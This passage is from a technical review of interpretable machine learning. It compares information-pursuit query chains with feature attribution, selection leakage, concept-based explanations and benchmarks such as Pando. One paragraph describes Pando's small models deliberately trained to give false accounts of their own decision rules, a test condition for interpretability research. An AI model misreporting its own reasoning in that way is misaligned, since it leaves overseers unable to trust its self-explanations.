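The first stage covers a wide range of histories, most of which would never occur in use. The second focuses on those the current querier produces, and adding it improved the balance between accuracy and length on most datasets. Training with the second stage alone often gave slightly better results than using both, but it is much slower because the querier has to run many times to build each history.

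### Speed, and a comparison with reinforcement learning

On the same computer, the 2022 method takes about 47 seconds to choose one query about a digit, and the trained querier takes 0.11 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 test digits would take about four weeks with the 2022 method and two hours with the trained querier.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward, is the obvious alternative for learning what to ask next. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their method with two versions of one such program: RAM, which receives a reward only for its final prediction, and RAM+, which receives one after every query. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of queries, scaled to allow for the size of the query set. A higher value means more accuracy for the same number of queries.

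| | Random queries | RAM | RAM+ | 2022 method | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| News topics | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| MNIST | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| KMNIST | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |

The variational method beats both reinforcement learners on all five tasks. It beats the 2022 method on two and is slightly behind on three, so it loses little performance by being faster. (The paper's appendix gives 0.664 instead of 0.680 for the news, which doesn't change the order.) The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning does worse because its rewards arrive only after many queries. RAM+, which gets rewards more often, does better than RAM in every row, which fits this explanation. On the news, with 1,000 words to choose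 from, the reinforcement learners do about as well as random selection.

The paper also reports accuracy with a cap of 20 queries on records of patients' symptoms. For simulated patients with 200 possible diseases, the variational method was 68.1 per cent accurate and a reinforcement learner called REFUEL was 54.8 per cent accurate. On two small sets of real records, with about 500 training cases each, the variational method scored 70.6 per cent to REFUEL's 71.8 on one and 80.6 to 75.7 on the other. BSODA, which like the 2022 system relies on a generative model, was slightly more accurate than both on each small set. The researchers expected this, because a generative model's assumptions can make up for scarce data.

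### Stopping early, or asking the wrong things

When a query chain is less accurate than a black box, there are two possible reasons. It may have stopped too soon, or the answers may never have contained the missing information. Writing Q(X) for the answers to all queries, the information loss splits into

I(X; Y) − I(S; Y) = [ I(X; Y) − I(Q(X); Y) ] + [ I(Q(X); Y) − I(S; Y) ].

The first bracket depends only on the query set and whatever answers the queries. No strategy can reduce it, so none can meet a limit ε below it. The second bracket is the information lost by stopping early, and it shrinks to zero as the chain grows.

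Chattopadhyay and colleagues report enough results to estimate how much accuracy is lost to each bracket, though no experiment here measures the brackets in bits. The first loss column in the table is the classifier's accuracy with every answer minus its accuracy at stopping. The second is the accuracy of a black box that sees the full input minus that of one that sees all the answers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and the queries are 49 overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

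| | Average length | Accuracy at stopping | Lost by stopping early (points) | Lost through the query set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 195.9 | 67.2% | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Birds | 18.8 | 75.2% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| MNIST | 6.3 | 97.1% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| KMNIST | 20.3 | 91.6% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 19.4 | 87.2% | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.8 | 93.6% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.8 | 75.2% | 3.6 | 0.0 |

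On the news, bird and FashionMNIST datasets, the query set loses far more information than stopping early does, so longer explanations would recover little. The word queries used for news ignore word order. In FashionMNIST, turning grey pixels black or white makes a coat look like a shirt. The bird attributes identify every species when the answers are perfect, so the loss there must come from the network that predicts the attributes from the photograph.

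The last column probably exaggerates the loss in some rows. Most of the black boxes that see the full input are strong networks from other papers, and the one for news is a large language model pretrained on a lot of other text. Part of their lead may come from better training rather than from information missing from the answers.

The CIFAR rows show no information loss from the query set because the patches together cover the whole picture in full colour. Even an explanation with few patches can reveal much of the picture. Ten patches of 64 pixels can cover up to 60 per cent of a 1,024-pixel picture, and the average CIFAR-100 explanation can cover up to 80 per cent. In one example, the program mistook a dog's snout in the first patch for a cat's face, and a later patch showing an ear settled the classification.

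### Choosing concepts by geometry

Both methods so far need a querier or a generative model trained for the task. *Orthogonal matching pursuit*, a method from signal processing, takes less computation. It describes a signal, such as a sound, as a weighted sum of a few standard components called atoms. It picks the atom most similar to the signal, subtracts what the chosen atoms can account for, and picks the next atom by its similarity to the remainder.

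The procedure resembles information pursuit, and Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, prove in 2023 that the two nearly coincide for a suitable, rather artificial choice of queries. Let x be the signal, d an atom and Z a random vector whose entries are independent standard normal variables. The target is the dot product of x with Z, and the answer to a query is the dot product of its atom with Z. The target and the answer are then jointly normal, and for such variables the information gain depends only on their correlation ρ:

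gain = −½ · log₂(1 − ρ²), with ρ = ⟨d, x⟩ / (‖d‖ · ‖x‖).

This ρ is the cosine of the angle between the atom and the signal, so the most informative query is the atom closest in direction to x or −x. If x is (0.8, 0.6) and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gains are 0.74 and 0.32 bits, so the first atom is chosen. That leaves (0, 0.6), which the second atom matches exactly. Later steps use the same formula after removing from both d and x the parts that the chosen atoms can account for. Ordinary matching pursuit leaves out part of the division by length. In simulations with random atoms, the two versions recovered the right atoms almost equally often.

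Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply this to photographs using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a tiger lies close to the phrase "striped fur". The atoms are the vectors of phrases that a language model proposed for each class. For a new picture, the program picks a few phrases and weights so that the weighted sum of the phrase vectors approximates the picture's vector. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the weights.

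The explanation for one picture of a tiger included "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" with positive weights, and "salty flavor" and "witch" with negative ones. In the explanation for a picture of an aircraft carrier, "originated in Sussex, England" got a large weight, but the classifier barely used it. This can happen because the search tries to describe the picture without regard to the label.

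Such an explanation isn't strictly a query chain, because the program compares every phrase with the picture's vector before choosing even the first one. This gives it an advantage at short lengths. With only a few phrases, it was more accurate than the variational method on all five image collections tested. Over the whole curve, it did better on three of the five, the exceptions being CIFAR-100, where the two were close, and the birds. But comparing phrases with the picture before choosing also permits selection leakage. The answers are also graded weights, which can carry more than one bit each.

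Picking phrases requires no training. Choosing 50 phrases for each of the 1.28 million training pictures in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, took about 40 hours, or a ninth of a second per picture. Choosing ten phrases for each took about six hours. Training the variational networks on the same collection took about four days.

### 2025: moving the concepts

CLIP learnt from internet captions, many of them vague or wrong, so its vector for a phrase may be slightly inaccurate. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, show that such errors can make predictions worse even in an ideal case, where the true concept vectors are at right angles and the input is a sum of k of them, each with a weight of size at least γ. They construct slightly wrong vectors, none off by more than a small distance ε, that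 raise the squared prediction error by at least about 0.4 · (k − 1) · ε² · γ². This bound grows with k, so small errors in the vectors can add up when an explanation uses many concepts.

To fix this, they adjust the vectors during training but keep each one within a distance of 0.1 from where it started. They also replace the step-by-step search with a single step that keeps every concept whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold, so the number of concepts varies between pictures.

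| | Average number of concepts | Share of the concept set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.1 | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.7 | 2.4% |
| Birds | 27.5 | 13.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 44.4 | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | 49.0 | 1.1% |

Liang and colleagues report that, at these lengths, their method is more accurate than both matching pursuit and a *concept bottleneck model* on every collection except the birds. A concept bottleneck model scores every concept and applies a linear classifier to the scores. They expected the exception because the concept bottleneck model used an image network trained specifically on birds. On ImageNet, their method took about two hours, while matching pursuit took about 33 hours on the same processor with the same number of concepts. Limiting matching pursuit to ten concepts reduced its time to six hours, but its accuracy fell to about 63 per cent.

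So the faster and more accurate method still shows a reader nearly 50 weighted concepts per ImageNet picture. What the concepts mean after training is also in some doubt. A vector keeps its phrase when it moves, and the only safeguard is a limit on how far it can move. On ImageNet the average shift was 0.097, so nearly every vector moved about as far as the limit allowed. This figure seems to leave out the movement from an earlier step, which spreads the vectors apart so that they are closer to right angles. The researchers prove that training moves the vectors towards their true positions, but only in a model where true positions exist and the vectors start close to them. For real phrases, they show examples that look sensible.

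### 2025: learning the query set

Kolek and colleagues (final version 2025) learn the query set itself while keeping every query a readable phrase. Training selects fewer than 1,000 queries that suit the task from a pool of about 300,000 phrases generated by language models. Each query has a movable point in CLIP's space, and the program uses the phrase nearest to that point. In one run, a query that began as "driver" became "driver on the road" and ended as "van on the road".

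The method builds on the variational networks, in which the querier refers to queries by number. If query 17 changes from "driver" to "van on the road", what the querier has learnt about number 17 is out of date. Training therefore alternates, updating the two networks four times for each update of the query set. Updating everything together reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ten queries from 95.12 to 87.00 per cent, but it made little difference to accuracy on some other datasets and slightly raised it on CIFAR-100.

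On all six collections tested, the learnt sets were more accurate than sets written by a language model. This held whether training started from the language model's list, from random phrases or from a spread of typical phrases.

Making the explanations readable lowers accuracy. CLIP gives a graded score for how well a phrase fits a picture, and the program rounds it to yes or no. On CIFAR-100 with 50 queries, for example, accuracy is 75.20 per cent with yes/no answers and 82.45 per cent with graded ones. The table shows the accuracy that Kolek and colleagues report with both restrictions, and how many percentage points the program gains when one of them is removed. RIVAL-10 is another collection with ten classes, and ImageNet-100 has 100 of ImageNet's classes.

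| | Cap on queries | Accuracy with readable phrases and yes/no answers | Gain with graded answers | Gain if queries needn't be phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.7% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.1% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.2% | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 84.0% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Birds | 100 | 74.5% | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Cars | 100 | 82.4% | 4.8 | −0.3 |

On the four harder collections, restricting answers to yes/no lost 4 to 7 points, more than requiring every query to be a phrase. On the cars, using real phrases lost nothing. A graded score can carry more than one bit, so 50 scores can hold much more information than 50 yes/no answers. Kolek and colleagues insist on rounding because a score contains information beyond whether the feature is present, and a reader can't tell what that information is. The same caution applies to the matching-pursuit explanations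 and those with refined concepts. An explanation with 50 graded weights is effectively longer than one with 50 yes/no answers, though their nominal length is the same.

The paper's learnt queries slightly outperform four concept bottleneck models, scoring 88.55 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 88.03 for the best of them. The comparison used graded answers and allowed up to 128 queries for CIFAR-10 and 823 for CIFAR-100. These limits appear to be the entire query sets, so the comparison does not test short explanations.

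Before rounding the answers, the program rescales the scores so that the best-fitting phrase in the query set gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then counts anything above 0.5 as "yes". A "yes" to "wings" therefore means that the phrase fits the picture well compared with the other phrases in the set. Replacing some of those phrases could change the answer for the same picture.

The published example is a photograph of a jellyfish. The program got a "yes" for "spaghetti-like strands", for "swims" and for "UFO", which fits the jellyfish's bell. It also got a "yes" for "anemone", which is wrong. The researchers present this error as an example of CLIP's unreliable answers. The query is also a problem because sea anemones are one of the classes the program was choosing between, so asking about them comes close to asking for the label itself. The training objective rewards queries for how well their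 answers predict the label and does not discourage phrases that name a class.

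## Experiments: query chains against feature attribution

Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2022) claim that query chains are shorter than the explanations from leading attribution methods and predict the label better. They support this with one experiment on the three collections of small black-and-white images, which compares information pursuit with integrated gradients and with DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks.

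### The 2022 comparison

An attribution map has no stopping point, so the experiment took the explanation length from information pursuit. The procedure for each test image was as follows:

1. Run information pursuit and count the 3 by 3 patches it reveals.
2. Run a conventional network on the image and compute an attribution map for the label it predicts.
3. Score each patch by the average of its pixels' scores, and pick the patch with the highest score.
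4. Set the scores of that patch's pixels to zero and pick again, until there are as many patches as in step 1.
5. Predict the label from those patches alone, using information pursuit's own autoencoder.

The researchers ran each attribution method in two versions, one with raw scores and one with absolute values. Raw scores are negative for pixels that count against the predicted label, so the selection tends to avoid those pixels. Absolute values ignore the sign, so the selection can also include pixels that count strongly against the label. The table shows how often the prediction from the patches matched the true label.

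| | MNIST | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information pursuit | 96.78% | 91.02% | 85.60% |
| Integrated gradients | 78.48% | 84.87% | 78.49% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 70.39% | 84.72% | 64.95% |
| DeepSHAP | 87.98% | 88.90% | 88.36% |
| DeepSHAP, absolute values | 84.80% | 84.56% | 84.35% |

Information pursuit beats the best attribution result by 8.8 percentage points on the digits and by 2.1 on the Japanese characters. On the clothes it loses to DeepSHAP by 2.8 points. The procedure makes the explanations equally long, so it doesn't directly test whether query chains are shorter.

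### What the accuracy figures measure

The score measures agreement with the true label, but the attribution maps explain the outputs of a particular network, including its mistakes. That network, which sees every patch, is right on 99.15 per cent of the digits, 95.10 per cent of the characters and 88.43 per cent of the clothes. If DeepSHAP's patches let the autoencoder reproduce all of the network's outputs on the clothes, the score would still be only 88.43 per cent, because each reproduced mistake would count as a failure. A test of how well the maps explain the network would have measured agreement with its outputs instead.

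The choice of judge, the model that predicts a label from the patches, also favours information pursuit. The judge is the same autoencoder that information pursuit uses to choose each patch and decide when to stop. Each query chain therefore consists of patches predicted to be useful to this judge, and normally ends once the judge is 99 per cent confident. The attribution patches come from a different network, and their number does not depend on the judge's confidence. A second, independent judge would have shown how much of information pursuit's lead comes from the choice of judge.

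Attribution methods also weren't designed to find a few patches that are sufficient together, which is the reason Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest for the result. If a pen stroke runs through two neighbouring patches, both may contribute to the network's output and get high scores, even though the second adds little once a reader has seen the first. Information pursuit would give the second patch a low gain. Integrated gradients may also do worse on these images because it gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. With an all-black baseline, it can't highlight an empty region, such as the hole in a 0, even if the network relies on it.

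The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, on two of the three collections, the top patches of an attribution map predict the label less well than a query chain of the same length. It is weak evidence about which method better explains an existing network.

### Better than the whole picture

On the clothing images, the autoencoder is right more often with DeepSHAP's selection of about 15 patches on average (88.36 per cent) than with all 676 patches (87.56 per cent). This is odd, because a few patches can't contain more information about the label than all of them do.

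One possible reason, which the paper doesn't discuss, is selection leakage. DeepSHAP computes its scores after the network has seen the whole image and predicted a label, and it gives the highest raw scores to the patches that favour this label. If choosing these patches steers the autoencoder towards the network's prediction, the autoencoder's accuracy should move towards the network's 88.43 per cent, and the two accuracies are almost identical. This is an inference from the published figures, and no experiment has tested it.

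*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes how such leakage can arise with SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and any other method that computes its scores for one chosen class. In one example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55 per cent chance of readmission and includes the words "denies chest pain". An explanation that highlights the words in favour of readmission would leave out "denies", and the remaining text might suggest an 80 per cent chance. The paper proves that an explanation computed for the predicted class can make that class look more probable than it is given the whole input.

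The bird-or-not classifier from the theory sections shows why this doesn't happen with a query chain. Its three queries are about feathers, a beak and wings, and each answer matches the output 90 per cent of the time. If a picture shows feathers and a beak but no wings, the three answers give "bird" a probability of 90 per cent, while the first two alone give it 98.8 per cent. A query chain may also stop after feathers and a beak, but it does so whether or not wings are visible, so 98.8 per cent of the pictures with that explanation are birds. A method that hides the answer about wings only when it is unfavourable gives the same explanation only to pictures with no visible wings, and 90 per cent of those are birds.

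Jethani and colleagues also prove a limit on this effect. If the judge's probabilities are correct and the method doesn't use the true label, the method's explanations can't on average predict the true label better than the full input does. DeepSHAP used the predicted label, so it could beat the full set of patches only because the autoencoder is imperfect. The conventional network extracts slightly more information from the same patches, and a selection based on its prediction can convey some of it.

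The results with absolute values fit this account. When the selection can include evidence against the predicted label, DeepSHAP's accuracy on the clothes drops from 88.36 to 84.35 per cent. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoder, which is badly overconfident on these images, does better without some patches that it handles poorly. Computing the maps for a label that the network did not predict would be a direct check. If the autoencoder then often returned that label, the selection would be causing the result.

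### Learned selectors and private codes

Selection leakage is much more extreme in *learned selectors* such as L2X and INVASE, which train two neural networks together. The selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and the predictor returns a label from those features alone. Both are trained to make accurate predictions from few features. These methods are attractive because a trained selector explains each new input in a single run, while LIME and KernelSHAP need many model calls.

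Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select one pixel from each handwritten digit, and its predictor then classified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. The pixel's position must convey the label, because the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The selector can recognise the digit itself and pick a different position for each class, and the predictor learns this code. The position of one pixel among 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits, and ten digits need at most 3.3. The paper proves that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution to the training objective selects at most one feature.

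To detect such codes, the researchers trained a separate evaluation model, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen sets of pixels. Its training doesn't use the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. The researchers built a new selector, REAL-X, whose predictor is also trained on random sets.

| | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
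| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Always guessing the most common digit would also be right about 11.4 per cent of the time. EVAL-X is an imperfect evaluator because its training keeps each pixel with probability one half. Its training images therefore have about 392 visible pixels and practically never just one, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar inputs. Training a new evaluator on each method's own selections, as the evaluation procedure ROAR does, would solve that problem. But the new evaluator would learn the code too, and L2X would again appear to explain digits from one pixel.

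The same study trained selectors on chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had the worst, 3.57. L2X's own predictor was still right for 75 per cent of the X-rays, so its accuracy did not reflect the radiologists' low ranking.

An independent judge prevents the selector and predictor from using a private code. The selector can still choose one-sided evidence, as in the bird-or-not example, because it has access to the whole input and can leave out whatever would lower the judge's confidence.

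### Why choosing from earlier answers prevents leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, work out exactly when a selection leaks. In a small example, there are two independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the label is the number of yeses:

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
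|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | first is yes | 2 |
| no | yes | second is yes | 1 |
| yes | no | second is no | 1 |
| no | no | nothing | 0 |

Each display occurs with only one label, so a predictor given the selector's rule is always right, although it sees only 0.75 features on average. No query chain can do this with fewer than two features. Someone who used only the displayed values would give the correct label a probability of 1/2 in the first three cases and 1/4 in the last. They would lose an average of 1.25 of the label's 1.5 bits of entropy, so most of the information comes from the choice of which features to show.

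Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows, not on the label or any hidden value. The selector in the example breaks this rule in the first row, where both features are yes. It shows "first is yes", but it would show something else if the second feature were no.

A query chain follows the rule because the strategy chooses each query before it has the answer and never withdraws an answer. Everything that influenced the choice is therefore part of the explanation. The researchers' method, SUWR, works the same way and comes with a proof that it has no leakage. They present it as the first such method, but the strategies that Chattopadhyay and colleagues defined in 2022 already choose each query using only earlier answers. Those strategies also meet the condition, apart from the mild leakage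 that the patience rule causes.

The rule matters most when one feature determines which others are relevant. The 2021 study of learned selectors gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is high, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A learned selector can use the troponin level to choose the scan, then show only the scan. The predictor can infer from receiving a scan that troponin was high, but a doctor reading the explanation wouldn't see the troponin result that determined the choice. A query chain has to include troponin before it can use the result to choose the next query. In three artificial tasks with a feature of this kind, L2X selected it for 24 to 62 per cent of inputs, INVASE for 38 to 47 per cent, and REAL-X for all of them.

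Even so, REAL-X leaks. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested it on a problem with ten yes/no features in five pairs, where the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are "yes". They chose a problem this small so that they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage at each explanation length. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features. A query chain would need 7.5 on average, because for each pair it has to ask about one feature and, half the time, about the other. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

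To avoid leakage, a strategy has to begin with the same query for every input, even if the picture would suggest a better one. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable, because any selection method without leakage is equivalent to a step-by-step one if every combination of feature values can occur.

Their definition is stricter than some purposes require, because it also rules out selections that reveal other features. In the loan example, suppose a method explains an approval by income and a guarantor whenever the applicant has both, and otherwise by income and savings. The second explanation reveals that the applicant has no guarantor. This counts as leakage under the definition, but it can't mislead anyone about the decision, because income and savings are enough for approval with or without a guarantor.

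The blind start doesn't seem to be much of a disadvantage on simple pictures. On FashionMNIST with 3 by 3 patches, SUWR needed six patches to beat the accuracy of a fixed set of ten, the same for every image. REAL-X did worse than the fixed set. SUWR recognised one pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, one of which showed the empty space above the bag.

The proof covers only the choice of queries, not the answers. If a neural network supplies the answers, as in the bird example, a chain can be free of selection leakage and still mislead a reader about what is in the picture.

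### Explaining a given model or building a new one

Feature attribution works on an existing model, so a hospital can use it to explain a diagnostic system it has bought. It also scores every feature, including ones nobody thought to ask about. For example, neural networks can detect diabetes from an electrocardiogram, though doctors don't yet know which part of the signal indicates it. Writing a query set for this task would be hard, but an attribution map could suggest where to look.

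Critics doubt that attribution maps can be trusted. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite studies in which several attribution methods behaved like edge detectors and hardly responded to changes in the model's parameters, and others in which attribution methods gave high scores to features the model didn't use. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, attribute a more general objection to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. On this argument, an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

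Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts often can't report how they reached a judgement, yet people rely on their explanations. Scientists also learn from idealised models they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps its user. They cite a study in which radiologists using an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also highlighted the relevant areas. They acknowledge that in other studies explanations made human–AI teams perform worse.

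This reply answers the claim that approximations are worthless, but it doesn't show that a particular attribution map is accurate. A highlighted area can help a radiologist because it contains the lesion, even if the network's output depended on something else.

Query chains avoid Rudin's objection as long as they explain only their own predictions, because the predictor uses only the query answers. This is the main argument for models that are interpretable by design. However, they require a new model, which needs a suitable query set and is often less accurate than the best black box.

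If the chain is supposed to explain an existing black box, it is also an approximation, so the same objection applies. The chain has to be trained on the black box's outputs, and the two models may use different evidence even if their labels nearly always match. For example, the classifier might label the penguin "fish" only because of the blue background, while the chain reaches the same label from the streamlined body and the water. An accurate attribution map would highlight the background, but the chain could include it only if the query set had a query about the background colour.

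### Newer tests of attribution

Attribution has improved since 2022 at the task it did badly on then. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents LiMA, which looks for a small set of image regions that work well together. LiMA divides a picture into regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most improves a combined score that includes the network's confidence in the label. A region that only repeats what the chosen ones contain adds little to the score, so LiMA is less likely to pick two patches of the same stroke. Readers can choose the length of the explanation by taking as many regions as they want, in the order LiMA added them.

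This method is greedy, like information pursuit, but no guarantee is claimed for it. The theorems on greedy selection require diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues point out that neural networks can violate this condition, because two regions may be worth more together than separately and some regions reduce the network's confidence.

The LiMA experiments covered eight large models and six collections of images and sounds. The *insertion* score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as the regions appear in order, and the *deletion* score measures how quickly it falls as they disappear. LiMA improved on earlier methods by an average of 36.3 per cent in insertion and 39.6 per cent in deletion. This test is fairer to attribution than the 2022 set-up because the scores come from the network being explained. However, the network has to classify partly hidden pictures, which may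 be unlike anything in its training data. LiMA also has access to the whole picture and prioritises regions that support a chosen label, so leakage is possible.

For misclassified pictures, LiMA looks for a small area that makes the network return the correct label with the rest of the picture hidden. The highest confidence it reached was on average 86.1 per cent above that of the best earlier methods. This helps diagnose errors, since the hidden part presumably contains whatever caused the mistake. But it also shows that selecting a few regions can produce a label that the network didn't give the whole picture. Finding a small area that produces a label therefore doesn't establish that this area was the reason for the original decision.

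Photographs don't come with a correct explanation to compare against, so other researchers have used classifiers whose workings they know. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used classifiers that compute logical formulae. They defined the correct importance of a variable as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change along with it to reverse the output. On the harder, non-monotone formulae with three features, exact Shapley values identified the most important features 40 per cent of the time, KernelSHAP 3 per cent, and B-ReX, the researchers' adaptation of the ReX program, 75 per cent. With ten features, the figures were 15 per cent for exact Shapley values, less than 1 per cent for KernelSHAP and 38 per cent for B-ReX.

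The benchmark has the same weakness as the 2022 experiment, because its measure of success matches what one of the compared methods is designed to estimate. B-ReX estimates the same quantity that defines the correct answer, while Shapley values measure something else. Take the formula "A or B" when both are true. Under the benchmark's definition, A and B each have an importance of 1/2, because reversing the output requires changing both. An earlier benchmark treated neither as relevant, since changing one alone has no effect. A query chain would end once A was found to be true, without including B. All three answers are correct by their own definitions. KernelSHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, and its very low score suggests that estimation errors or the treatment of ties also played a large part.

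### The Pando benchmark

A better measure of success is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, because this isn't tied to any one definition of importance. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small language models, each trained to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree. The input has ten fields, such as colour and price, and the tree uses one to four of them.

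For each model, an investigator received ten random inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the results of one explanation method for those inputs. The investigator, itself a language model, then wrote down a rule that a second language model applied to predict the decisions on 90 other inputs. Zhong and colleagues had also trained some of the 720 models to describe their rule truthfully and others to describe a false one, to tell when an investigator succeeded merely by asking the model. The table shows the average accuracy, with a margin of error of about two points.

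| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Models not trained to explain | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a refined form of gradient attribution. Circuit tracing, which maps the internal steps of a computation, gave no reliable benefit, nor did several other methods that read a model's internal state. Attribution helped in all three conditions, so it carries information about the decisions, but the gain was modest. A simple program scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent, about the same as gradient attribution, by taking a vote among the decision trees that fitted the ten examples. Its only other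 information was that the rule was a decision tree.

Attribution was much better at identifying the right fields than at predicting decisions. For models not trained to explain themselves, the score for naming the right fields rose from 61.6 with no explanation to 78.4 with relevance patching. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and superfluous fields. With trees that use four fields, this score rose from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy in predicting decisions rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent, not far above guessing. An attribution score can show that price matters without showing that the limit is 20,000 or that it applies only to red cars. A query chain would contain these conditions if its query set included them.

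Pando did not test query chains, but it would be well suited to testing them because the correct chain for every input is known. The queries are the fields along the branch that the input follows in the tree, and their number is the explanation length. The main limitations are that the rules are artificial, the models are small, and the ten inputs are random. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the investigator choose its inputs.

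### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the outputs of a single trained classifier as the target for both methods. The query chain would learn from those outputs, and the attribution method would explain them directly. Both would build their explanations from the same query set, such as the same patches, because their lengths aren't comparable otherwise. They should be compared over a range of query budgets, so that neither method's stopping point determines the other's.

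The judge should be independent of both methods and trained on random selections of the same size as the explanations, which would avoid the problem with EVAL-X. The score should be the average KL divergence between the classifier's output given the full input and the judge's prediction from the explanation. This is the information loss that the query problem limits, and Jethani and colleagues (2023) prove that the best possible attribution method, by their measure, minimises the same divergence averaged over all explanation lengths. A method that exaggerates the evidence for the predicted label would score worse whenever the classifier is uncertain.

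This penalty disappears for a deterministic classifier, because the correct probability of the predicted label is always 1. A second judge would therefore be needed, trained on each method's own selections so that it can learn patterns in what the method selects. If both judges are accurate, the difference between their average losses is the leakage in bits. In the toy example, where the program shows only "no feathers" for a dog, the first judge would lose 2 bits on every dog and the second would lose none. Dogs make up an eighth of the pictures, so the leakage is 0.25 bits. For a query chain without the patience rule, the difference should be zero.

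Two simple baselines, a random selection of patches and one fixed set for every input, would help interpret the results. Oosterhuis and colleagues found that a fixed set was nearly as good as SUWR on handwritten digits once the explanation included more than thirty pixels. The test should also report model calls and training time, since a query chain needs a lot of training before the first explanation, while attribution usually needs more computation for each new one. Some of the classifiers should follow a known rule, as in Pando. A judge can only measure how well an explanation predicts the output, but comparing the explanation with a known rule also shows whether it names the features the classifier used.

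## Applied studies: medical images, reports and patient questioning

In medicine, the answers to queries are often unreliable. A scan may not show the organ that a query is about, a report may not mention it, and a language model may be overconfident. Since 2025, researchers have adapted information pursuit to each of these problems, using medical images, radiology reports and simulated patients. Each study built a new predictor for a recorded label or exam answer, so none of them explains a separate black box. The studies show that the method can run on medical data, but no doctor used the explanations to make a decision, so whether they would improve decisions is untested.

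### What a wrong or missing answer costs

Suppose a classifier outputs "bird" for half of all pictures, and the only query is whether the animal has feathers. A correct answer would determine the classifier's output. In one picture in five, whatever the animal, the relevant part is out of sight. A network that must answer yes or no can only guess on those pictures, so 10 per cent of all its answers are wrong. As in the earlier example with this error rate, the query's gain drops to 0.53 bits, so no strategy can reduce the information loss below 0.47 bits.

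If the network may answer "unknown" on those pictures, the gain is 0.8 bits and the lowest possible loss is 0.2. The improvement comes from separating the good answers from the guesses, since the network has no more information about the hidden animals than before. The strategy can also use an "unknown" answer to decide when to try another query.

A query set that is sufficient with true answers can therefore be insufficient when a network supplies the answers. In the bowel cancer example, the network may answer "no" both for a patient whose lymph nodes look normal and for one whose lymph nodes are out of view, though their risks differ. The theoretical bounds for noisy answers assume a single error rate, so they don't cover this case.

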